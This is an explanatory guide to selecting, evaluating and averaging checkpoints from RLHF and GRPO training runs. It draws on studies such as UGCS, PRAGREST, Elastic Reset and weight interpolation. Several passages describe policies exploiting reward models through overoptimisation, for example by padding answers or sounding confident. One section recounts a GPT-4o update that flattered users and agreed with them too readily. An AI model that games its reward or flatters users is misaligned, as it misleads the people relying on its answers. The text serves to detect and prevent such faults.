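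A KL budget means keeping the last checkpoint below a fixed KL divergence from the initial policy. It takes no extra work, but its value depends on the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' formula with α = 1, a higher β_g means the reward model is easier to exploit. A 50-nat budget keeps 94% of the best possible gain when β_g is 0.3. When β_g is 0.25, the budget selects a checkpoint too early in the run and keeps 72%. When β_g is 0.5, quality peaks at about 7 nats, and the checkpoint at 50 nats keeps only 11%.

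A separate reward model is a better check if it was trained on different comparisons, as Bai and colleagues' train and test models were. A high position on a public ranking is a weak reason to choose one. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, used each one for PPO, and compared the resulting win rates with the reward models' benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.34 for RewardBench and 0.78 for RM-Bench, two tests of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. It was 0.89 for their own benchmark, which tests what a reward model's internal representations contain. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.34 cannot be distinguished from zero. The study used the reward models for training, so it does not directly show which would rank checkpoints best.

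An AI judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so Huo and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and discarded the pairs on which the verdict changed. This doubles the number of calls and doesn't correct for a preference for long answers, which affects both orders equally. If one checkpoint's answers are 40% longer than another's, it helps to compare win rates among answers of similar length. A judge from the model family that labelled the preference data is also a poor choice, because the reward model may have learned that family's preferences.

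Human judgements are the closest available approximation to the preferences RLHF is meant to satisfy, but their expense limits how many checkpoints raters can compare. Comparing 20 checkpoints with the starting model on 400 prompts each takes 8,000 judgements, while comparing three finalists takes 1,200. Raters can also share the weaknesses of the people who labelled the training comparisons. If both groups tend to believe confident answers, the raters will favour a policy that has learned to sound confident.

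Benchmarks are more useful for ruling checkpoints out than for ranking them. A checkpoint that has lost the ability to program is a bad candidate, but one that scores a point higher on a mathematics benchmark may be no better at answering ordinary questions.

### Scoring checkpoints from the training log

Evaluating every checkpoint on new prompts takes time. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a better signal in data that training already produces. Their method, UGCS, scores a checkpoint by the rewards on the questions the policy was least certain about shortly before the save.

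For each training question, the policy samples N answers, and the program logs each answer's reward and token probabilities. The uncertainty of a question s is

$$u(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(-\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid s,\, a_{i,<t})\right)$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is token t of answer i, $a_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $T_i$ is the answer's length. If the policy typically gives its own tokens a probability of 0.9, u is about 0.1; at 0.6 it is about 0.5. Dividing by length prevents long answers from counting as uncertain merely because they have more tokens.

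The program then takes all questions from a window of training steps just before the save, sorts them by u, and keeps the most uncertain p per cent. The checkpoint's score is its average reward on those questions, and the program selects the checkpoint with the highest score. The reasoning is that almost any checkpoint can solve the easy questions, so the hard ones are a better measure of how well the model generalises.

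Nguyen and colleagues tested this with GRPO on three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They ran every combination of model and training data with three seeds, and each run lasted 1,000 steps and produced ten checkpoints. At eight questions per step, a window of 100 steps contains 800 questions. At p = 3, a score depends on only 24 of them, with eight answers each.

That is a small sample. If the policy solves 30% of such questions, the score varies by 3 to 9 points from sampling alone, depending on how similar the answers to each question are. Each window also contains different questions. Because the answers come from the 100 steps before the save, the score measures slightly earlier versions of the policy, and a collapse in the last five steps would hardly change it.

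The comparison covered four sets of test problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on two of them for Qwen3-0.6B, the strongest of the three models, with the standard deviation over three seeds. GSM8K and GSM-symbolic contain school mathematics, and DeepScaleR contains competition problems.

| Training data and test | Highest training reward | Highest validation reward | Last checkpoint | UGCS |
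|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OlympiadBench | 23.8 ± 1.7 | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 25.6 ± 1.6 | 25.1 ± 2.7 |
| GSM8K, AMC 2023 | 47.5 ± 2.0 | 52.5 ± 13.9 | 47.5 ± 4.3 | 50.8 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR, OlympiadBench | 26.0 ± 1.8 | 25.1 ± 2.1 | 26.9 ± 2.3 | 28.7 ± 0.7 |
| DeepScaleR, AMC 2023 | 50.0 ± 2.5 | 47.5 ± 6.6 | 54.2 ± 5.2 | 55.0 ± 2.1 |
| GSM-symbolic, OlympiadBench | 26.7 ± 2.5 | 25.1 ± 1.4 | 25.6 ± 3.1 | 24.4 ± 2.5 |
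| GSM-symbolic, AMC 2023 | 50.0 ± 7.1 | 52.5 ± 2.5 | 47.5 ± 4.3 | 56.7 ± 4.7 |

UGCS comes first in three of the six rows and last in one, and many of the gaps are smaller than the spread between seeds. Nguyen and colleagues count it as best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 combinations of model, training data and test.

The average gains look less convincing when separated by test. Across the nine combinations of model and training data, UGCS beat the last checkpoint by an average of 2.8 points on AMC 2023, 1.5 on MATH-500 and 0.4 on OlympiadBench, with no gain on Minerva Math. AMC 2023 has only about 50 problems, so one problem changes the score by about 2 points. Nguyen and colleagues used MATH-500 to choose p for each model and training set, so it is not an independent test. Although UGCS does not need a validation set to score checkpoints, these experiments used one to choose p.

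Choosing checkpoints by validation reward worked surprisingly badly, and was never the best method when the training data was DeepScaleR. This may be because the validation problems resembled the training data, while some of the tests were much harder. A selection set has to resemble the prompts that the finished model will face. The method also took a lot of compute. The validation sets were as large as the training window, so scoring ten checkpoints took about as many responses as the whole training run.

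UGCS would need changes to work in PPO with a learned reward. In these experiments the reward came from checking mathematical answers, so an average of 0.4 meant much the same in every window. With a reward model, one window may score higher only because of its prompts. Subtracting the starting model's scores would correct for that, but not for errors in the reward model, which may be most common on the unfamiliar responses that UGCS selects. The experiments did not test the method on human preferences.

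### Fixing the rule in advance

An engineer who looks at several measures and then decides which one matters can justify almost any checkpoint. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *PRAGREST* by writing down the selection rule for their GRPO runs, which trained models, mainly Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

They saved a checkpoint at every optimiser step. The selection set had 100 new questions for each of six kinds of inference, and they removed any question that also appeared in the training data. Every checkpoint of a model answered the same questions, always choosing the most likely token, so random sampling could not favour one of them. They selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy and broke ties in favour of the later step.

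A frozen copy of the original model judged whether each answer was correct, both for the training reward and for checkpoint selection. Park and colleagues acknowledge that selection accuracy is therefore the training reward on held-out data. The judge agreed with people on 80 of 100 examples, and people rejected 22% of the answers it accepted. A policy that learned to write more of these wrongly accepted answers would score higher in both training and selection.

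Over three runs of the 14-billion-parameter model, the selected checkpoints improved on the supervised starting point on three of four test benchmarks. For example, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.0% on PragMega and from 84.2% to 85.1% on Ludwig, but fell from 80.1% to 79.8% on MetoQA. The judge's errors evidently did not ruin the models, though these results cannot show whether another checkpoint would have been better.

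When checkpoints tie and the policy can exploit the reward, the earlier step is safer, because stopping too early usually does less harm than stopping too late. Park and colleagues favor the later step, calling it more conservative because it reflects more of the training signal.

In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) separated checkpoint selection from final testing more strictly. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model that writes drawing code from an image. The model makes a first attempt, sees the result and tries again, and a fixed rule keeps the better version. Of 1,095 examples dated 2026, they used 150 to choose a checkpoint and make other development decisions, and kept 945 for the final test.

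Step 100 performed best on the 150 examples. Its code produced a valid image in 97.3% of cases, compared with 95.3% at step 125, a difference of three images. Step 100 also scored better on four measures of visual similarity. Only one of these had been used as the training reward, so the other three acted like separate reward models, and their agreement is better evidence than the three-image difference.

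Tian and colleagues then fixed their choice and ran the final test, where the rate was 94.2%. Some drop is normal, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. On first attempts alone, step 125 did slightly better than step 100 on the final test, with valid images in 93.5% of cases against 92.7%. Of the four visual measures, two slightly favoured step 125 and two slightly favoured step 100. Overall, the two checkpoints were about equally good. Because the 945 test examples had not influenced the choice, 94.2% is a fair estimate of the chosen model's performance on similar images.

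### When tests and metrics disagree

In *Paritok-4B*, Shi and Chen (2026) report that they did not choose the checkpoint with the best score. Their 4-billion-parameter model shortens the files and command outputs that a coding agent sends to a larger model. They trained it by supervised learning on a teacher model's outputs, so there was no reward model to exploit, but they still had to choose a checkpoint.

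They compared the last five checkpoints on 100 file segments from code projects outside the training data.

| Checkpoint | Agreement with the teacher on what to discard | Text kept | Similarity to the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,800 | 47% | 23.3% | 30.1 |
| Step 2,000 (released) | 49% | 23.6% | 34.2 |
| Step 2,200 | 50% | 22.1% | 33.2 |
| Step 2,400 | 49% | 23.1% | 34.4 |
| Step 2,538 (final) | 50% | 25.0% | 34.8 |

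The final checkpoint's text was closest to the teacher's but compressed least. Step 2,200 scored marginally best overall, but Shi and Chen released step 2,000 because it was the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads. The differences in the metrics were too small to separate the candidates, since one percentage point here is one segment.

Four tests are also few, and behavioural evidence can mislead. Shi and Chen also faulted the final checkpoint for compressing protected text more than recent text on one workload, when it should have done the reverse. But their training data had a slight tendency in the same direction, with the teacher's outputs keeping a median of 37.9% of protected segments and 40.8% of recent ones. The final checkpoint may have learned this tendency from the data, in which case choosing an earlier checkpoint only hides a problem in the data.

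OpenAI made the opposite decision with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Before release, its offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive results, began to withdraw it a few days later, and called the release the wrong decision.

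The company's release evaluations did not include a test for sycophancy. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User approval thus influenced both the training and the decision to release. If people tend to like flattery in a single conversation, a trial that measures whether they like the model will not reveal sycophancy. The testers' impressions were less precise than the metrics, but training had not optimised for them.

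OpenAI does not name the reinforcement-learning algorithm in its account, and the decision concerned a finished update rather than several checkpoints from one run. The problem would be the same with PPO, because any selection signal that resembles the reward will miss the same flaws.

### A procedure for a PPO run

Before training starts, engineers should divide the evaluation prompts into a selection set and a final test set, and remove any that also appear in the training data. They should also write down which measure will rank the checkpoints, how they will break ties, and what a checkpoint must achieve to be released. They should include the starting model among the candidates.

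Suppose the run leaves 20 checkpoints. A quick screening round comes first, using 200 responses from each. A program can count empty answers, repeated passages and responses that hit the length limit, and a person can read 20 responses from each checkpoint. Capability benchmarks also belong at this stage, with a limit on how far scores may fall. When Park and colleagues ran this kind of check on the model they had selected, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.7% on a sample of the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, down from 71.6% before training. The sample had roughly 1,200 questions, so a drop of that size could be noise, and a limit of half a point would reject sound checkpoints.

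An AI judge or a separate reward model can then rank the remaining checkpoints. With 15 checkpoints and 400 selection prompts, comparing each answer with a reference answer in both orders takes 12,000 judge calls. The ranking should not be based on the training reward, but plotting that reward beside the judge's win rate helps show where overoptimisation began. When two checkpoints are too close to separate, the one with the lower KL divergence is the safer choice.

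A more useful group of finalists than an automatic top three would be the checkpoint the judge scores highest, the one the separate reward model scores highest if it is different, and a good checkpoint from much earlier in the run. The top three may be neighbours, and neighbouring checkpoints are often nearly the same model, with the same faults, so they offer people little real choice.

People then compare the finalists with the starting model and with each other, without knowing which model is which. Three finalists and the starting model make six pairs, which require 2,400 judgements at 400 per pair. Some prompts should come from real use, since that was where Shi and Chen's candidates finally differed.

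Behavioural tests can reveal specific faults that an average preference score hides. A test for sycophancy might use 200 prompts in which a user confidently states something false. If the starting model agrees with 10% of them and a finalist with 18%, the difference is more than twice its standard error, and it counts against the finalist even if people prefer its answers overall. Similar sets can test for needless refusals, invented facts and unsafe advice. Rare faults need more prompts, because even 300 responses without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%.

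If an experienced tester dislikes a finalist for reasons that no metric captures, the next step is for the tester to write 50 or 100 prompts that should bring out the disliked behaviour and run them on every finalist. This takes a day or two and makes a vague objection testable.

The procedure must allow every checkpoint to be rejected, because choosing the least bad one would leave its faults in the released model. A reasonable bar might be that a finalist wins at least 55% of its comparisons with the starting model and does no worse on any behavioural test. If every finalist fails, the starting model stays in use and the checkpoints can be used to diagnose what went wrong. A fault in all of them points to the reward model or the data. If the fault appears only in later checkpoints, a shorter or more strongly penalised run might work.

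If a finalist passes, the engineers run the final test on it once. If the result is poor, they should go back to training and use a new test set next time, because trying the second-best checkpoint on the same set would make the final test another round of selection.

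## Errors in choosing a checkpoint, and averaging as an alternative

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) describes selecting the checkpoint with the highest validation score as common practice. That score usually overestimates the checkpoint's true performance, even if the prompts are new and the engineers fixed the selection rule in advance, because every score is partly luck and choosing the highest favours checkpoints with lucky scores.

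### How much the winner's score exaggerates

Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true win rate of 60% against the starting model, and an engineer tests each one on 500 prompts. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 20 averages 1.87 standard errors. The highest-scoring checkpoint therefore scores about 64.1% on average, 4.1 points above its true win rate, although it is no better than the other 19.

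Engineers normally test every checkpoint on the same prompts, which makes the errors correlated. An easy set of prompts raises all the scores together and favours no checkpoint. With n checkpoints, m prompts, a true win rate p and a correlation c between the scores, the winner's average lead over the average checkpoint is

$$e_n\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}\,\sqrt{1-c}$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values. At c = 0.7, the part of the error that differs between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the winner's lead falls to about 2.2 points.

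| Equally good checkpoints | Inflation with independent errors | Inflation at a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 4.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 3.0 points |

Testing more checkpoints increases the inflation only slowly. Using 2,000 prompts instead of 500 halves every figure in the table.

Checkpoints in a real run differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is usually better than average, but by less than its measured lead. If true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors that differ between checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, then on average about 41% of a measured lead is real. A checkpoint that scores 3 points above the average is then probably only about 1.2 points better.

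### Getting a fairer estimate

Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt removes the noise they share. Suppose checkpoint A beats the starting model on 310 of 500 prompts and checkpoint B on 290, a difference of 4 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a standard error of 3.1 points for that difference, so A leads by 1.3 standard errors. But if A alone wins on 46 prompts, B alone wins on 26, and the two have the same result on the other 428, the prompt-by-prompt comparison gives a standard error of 1.7 points, and A leads by 2.4 standard errors.

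A paired comparison does not remove the effect of selection. If A scored highest among 20 equally good checkpoints, luck alone would put it about 1.4 of these smaller standard errors ahead of a typical one of the others.

A checkpoint that did well by chance on the first set of prompts has no advantage on a fresh set. But choosing the best checkpoint on the fresh set is another round of selection, so its score will also tend to be too high. If the engineer retests three equally good finalists on 1,000 new prompts, the best score will be about 0.7 points too high at the same correlation. The engineer therefore still needs the untouched final test set.

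Smoothing replaces each checkpoint's score with the average of its own score and those of the checkpoints immediately before and after it. If the errors that differ between checkpoints are independent, this reduces their standard deviation from 1.2 points to 0.7. Neighbouring PPO checkpoints are similar models, so their errors tend to be alike and the reduction will often be smaller.

Smoothing also flattens narrow peaks and can lead to rejecting a sound checkpoint saved just before a collapse. If three successive scores are 62%, 63% and 15%, the average for the middle checkpoint is 47%. The median is 62%, so smoothing with a median is safer for runs with sudden failures.

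Comparing two training methods may not require picking a checkpoint. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, evaluated their pre-training runs every 1,000 steps and averaged the differences between paired runs over the second half of training. They called a gain stable only if its average exceeded its standard deviation across those checkpoints. If PPO runs were compared this way, a late collapse would count against the method that suffered it.

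### Luck in the test and luck in the weights

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of noise in scores during pre-training. One is measurement, such as luck in the answers a model samples. The other is the weights, because noisy updates can leave a checkpoint unusually good or bad for its stage of training.

More prompts and more samples reduce only the measurement noise. Chance variation in the weights can bring a real gain, since a saved checkpoint does not change. If its weights happen to perform well, the released model will keep the benefit, and a retest on fresh prompts should confirm it.

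But the benefit may be limited to the prompts used for selection. Nishida and colleagues tracked seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters and found that scores rose and fell between checkpoints throughout pre-training. Many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, and larger models were not consistently more stable. A checkpoint that happens to get the borderline questions right in one test may get other borderline questions wrong in the next.

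### When a report shows only the best seed

Choosing among seeds has the same effect as choosing among checkpoints. Lin and colleagues ran their final PPO configuration with three seeds and kept the best models. They were studying what a well-trained policy forgets, so a collapsed run would have been of little use, and they describe PPO's failures openly. But if a paper reports only the best seed, readers cannot tell how often the algorithm works.

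If 40% of runs collapse, all three runs in a three-run experiment will collapse only about 6% of the time, so researchers can report at least one successful run from about 94% of such experiments. A team that does only one run still has a 40% chance of failure.

Reporting the best seed also favours algorithms whose results vary more between seeds. If algorithm A has an average win rate of 60% with a standard deviation of 6 points between seeds, its best of three runs averages 65.1%. Algorithm B, with an average of 62% and a standard deviation of 1 point, reaches only 62.8%, so A looks better although a typical run of B is better. Giving one algorithm more attempts distorts the comparison further. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three runs beats a single run of the same algorithm by 2.5 points on average.

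*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* reports more of what a reader needs. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with repeated GRPO, with and without an added procedure called CARE. Over five seeds, the final score averaged 20.7% without CARE (interval 15.7% to 25.1%) and 20.4% with it (10.9% to 28.6%). The averages are almost equal, but reporting only the best seed could easily have put CARE ahead, because its results were more spread out. The study also gives the average peak score and average last score within each stretch of training, which shows how much performance a run loses after its peak.

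The invented results below show why both kinds of score matter. Each algorithm has five runs, and all figures are win rates on an untouched test set.

| Algorithm | Selected checkpoint of each run | Average | Last checkpoint of each run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66, 64, 61, 63, 62 | 63.2% | 65, 5, 58, 8, 60 | 39.2% |
| B | 63, 62, 62, 61, 62 | 62.0% | 62, 61, 62, 60, 61 | 61.2% |

If the table reported only the best selected checkpoint, it would show A ahead of B, 66% to 63%. It would omit the collapse of two of A's five runs, which is visible in the last checkpoints. A is slightly ahead when engineers save and select checkpoints well, so it could suit a team with a good evaluation procedure, but B is far safer for a team that releases the last checkpoint of a run.

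A report on PPO should give the last-checkpoint result of every run. It should also give the number of failed runs, including any that the researchers stopped early, and state what they counted as a failure. Results from a selected checkpoint are useful too, if the report also states how many checkpoints the researchers compared and on which prompts.

### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Instead of choosing one checkpoint from several that are about equally good, engineers can average their weights. The result is a single model of the same size, which costs no more to run than any of the originals. Three methods go by similar names:

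| Method | How it combines weights | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint averaging | Takes the mean of several saves from one run | Cancels noise between nearby checkpoints |
| Moving average | Updates a second copy during training, giving recent policies more weight | Provides a steadier version of the policy at any time |
| Interpolation | Mixes the starting model with the trained model | Gives up some reward to recover lost abilities |

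Checkpoint averaging works best when the weights fluctuate around a good value. Suppose the best value of one weight is 1.0 and four checkpoints have it at 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. Their average is 1.0, so the averaged model is better than all four. If the weight is climbing steadily through 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the average is 0.7, which is worse than the last checkpoint. If the run is overoptimised and the weight has moved past its best value, through 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the average is 1.3, which is better than the last checkpoint but worse than the first.

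Averaging checkpoints cancels variation in different directions, but not a drift that they all share. If every checkpoint has learned to pad its answers, the averaged model will probably pad them too.

Nishida and colleagues give an argument for why averaging steadies the score. When the checkpoints are close enough that the score changes almost linearly between them, the averaged model scores about the mean of their individual scores. Any gain beyond the mean must come from curvature, as in the example where the errors lie on both sides of the best value. In their 13-billion-parameter model, averaging raised the overall score over the last fifth of training slightly, from 0.477 to about 0.48, and reduced its standard deviation from 0.006 to about 0.004.

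According to Wang and colleagues, averaging N checkpoints can reduce the variance of the weight noise by a factor of N if the noise in each checkpoint is independent. Successive checkpoints of a PPO run build on each other, so the reduction is likely to be smaller. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, averaging five checkpoints reduces the variance to only 60% of its original value, instead of 20%.

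Their experiments averaged checkpoints to get a clearer view of progress, while training continued from the unaveraged weights. Averaging four checkpoints made scores follow the order of training more closely on 13 of 14 benchmarks. Agreement with training order is a sensible measure for pre-training, where later checkpoints should be better. It would be misleading for a PPO run that has passed its peak, because scores that kept rising with training would be a sign that the evaluation had missed the overoptimisation.

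### A collapsed checkpoint can spoil the average

The argument for averaging depends on the checkpoints' weights being close together. If one of five checkpoints is 50 times as far from the others as they are from each other, it shifts the average by about ten times their normal separation. A neural network's behavior is not linear in its weights over long distances, so the averaged model won't necessarily keep four-fifths of the ability and may be unusable.

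The nearest available evidence comes from pre-training. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) merged checkpoints of Baichuan2 and tested them on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Merging the checkpoints from 1,980 billion and 2,200 billion training tokens gave 56.65% accuracy, compared with 54.98% for the later of the two and 54.82% for the final checkpoint. But merging the checkpoint from 2,200 billion tokens with one from only 220 billion gave 25.26%. The early checkpoint scored 23.89% on its own, so the merged model lost nearly all of the later checkpoint's advantage on C-Eval.

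This result shows that a weak and distant model can do much more harm than its share of the average suggests. The early checkpoint was undertrained rather than collapsed, though, so the effect of including a checkpoint from after a PPO failure may differ. Engineers should check every checkpoint for broken output before averaging and leave out any saved after a collapse began.

The averaged model also has to pass the same evaluation as the checkpoints that went into it, because their results do not guarantee that it behaves well. Trying many combinations and keeping the best brings back the inflated scores that averaging might have helped to avoid. One way to limit this is to fix a single rule in advance, such as averaging the chosen checkpoint with its two neighbours.

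### What pre-training suggests about the size of the gain

Pre-training has no reward model to exploit, but its results can still indicate when there is much weight noise to remove.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports one of the largest tests of checkpoint averaging, on a model with 120 billion parameters. While the learning rate was constant, merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest single checkpoint on the average of 12 benchmarks. The merged score was the best of three averaging windows at each point, so selection probably accounts for a small part of the gap. NVIDIA gradually lowered the learning rate during the last fifth of training, and the gap had almost disappeared by the end.

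Reports differ on whether merging checkpoints can produce a better model than lowering the learning rate in this way. NVIDIA notes that it did in earlier work on a method called WSM. With a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA saw similar gains when merging replaced a short decay of about 500 billion tokens, but not when it replaced decays of 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion tokens. The company still chose a merged checkpoint as the base for later training.

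A likely explanation is that lowering the learning rate and averaging checkpoints both reduce the noise left by large updates, so a run that has already had a long decay has less to gain from averaging. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) supports this indirectly, citing 2023 work by Sanyal and colleagues in which averaging helped more at high learning rates and with widely spaced checkpoints. PPO usually runs at a much lower learning rate than pre-training, which may leave less weight noise between neighbouring checkpoints. Spacing them further apart would add variation, but also more of the drift that averaging cannot cancel.

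The weighting of checkpoints in an average can also matter. *Extra-Merge* (2026) compared a plain average of recent pre-training checkpoints with moving averages that favoured the newest ones, and the plain average gave the lowest and steadiest validation loss. For PPO, the best weighting could depend on whether the policy is fluctuating or drifting.

### Moving averages during reinforcement learning

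A moving average of the policy's weights responds slowly to a sudden failure. If it keeps 99% of its old value after every round, the weights from ten rounds of collapse make up about 10% of the average, and those from 100 rounds make up 63%. The average may therefore remain usable for a short time after the policy itself has failed. It still needs the same safeguards as any other average, because even a 10% share of weights very far from the earlier ones could damage it.

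*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) replaces the policy with its moving average at regular intervals during training, then resets the moving average to the starting model. If the policy has moved 10 units from the start along one direction and its moving average has moved 6, the reset puts the policy at 6 and the moving average at 0. Training then continues from a policy that has drifted less but keeps part of its progress.

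The resets follow a schedule, so they do not depend on anyone noticing a collapse. The method also leaves the reward and the training objective unchanged. In tests ranging from a small translation task to a chatbot for technical questions based on LLaMA-7B, it achieved more reward with less drift in the same number of steps. Comparing reward and drift together is fairer than comparing rewards alone, since a policy can often gain reward by drifting further, but less drift does not by itself show that people prefer the answers.

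*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the conflict between reward and drift. Its method merges policy weights at three stages, making merging part of the alignment process rather than only a step after a run finishes.

### Mixing the trained model with its starting point

Lin and colleagues studied interpolation as a remedy for forgetting, often called the alignment tax: the loss of general abilities as RLHF raises the reward. If θ₀ is the starting model and θ the trained one, the mixed model has weights

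$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

where α runs from 0 to 1. Early stopping selects a model that the run actually passed through. Interpolation instead selects a point on the straight line between the run's first model and its last, which training may never have visited.

The main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B and a simpler algorithm than PPO. In each of ten iterations, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

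To compare the remedies, Lin and colleagues plotted reward against performance on these three kinds of task. For early stopping, they used the models after two, four, six and eight iterations. They also tested penalties on changes to the weights, LoRA, a penalty on changes to the model's outputs, and a moving average. Interpolation gave more reward than nearly all of the alternatives for the same amount of forgetting. They took the moving average from the work on Elastic Reset but do not describe any resets, so they did not test the full method.

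Mixing pre-training text into the training data did better than interpolation on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pre-training text as alignment data.

A separate experiment used PPO with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but interpolation reduced it much more for a given loss of reward. Interpolation also required less compute, because one trained model gives a range of mixtures, while each KL coefficient needs a separate run. But it cannot replace the KL penalty during training, because it requires a sound trained model, and the runs with weaker penalties collapsed.

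These results concern forgetting and do not show that interpolation corrects overoptimisation. The reward was measured with a reward model, so some of the reward that interpolation preserved could have come from exploiting that model's errors. Moving an overoptimised policy back towards its starting point reduces drift and so might recover some true quality, but testing that would require human comparisons or a separate reward model.

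The layers respond differently to mixing. When Lin and colleagues mixed only the first eight of the model's 26 layers with those of the starting model, both the reward and the general abilities improved. They then developed a version with a different α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this version raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and the reading-comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93. On a second Zephyr model, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%.

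Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, but engineers should test that value before using it. Under their formula, α = 0.2 gives a mixture of 80% starting model and 20% trained model, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that alignment performance did not suffer. Trying α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the selection prompts requires no further training. The chosen mixture then needs a test on fresh prompts, as any selected checkpoint does.
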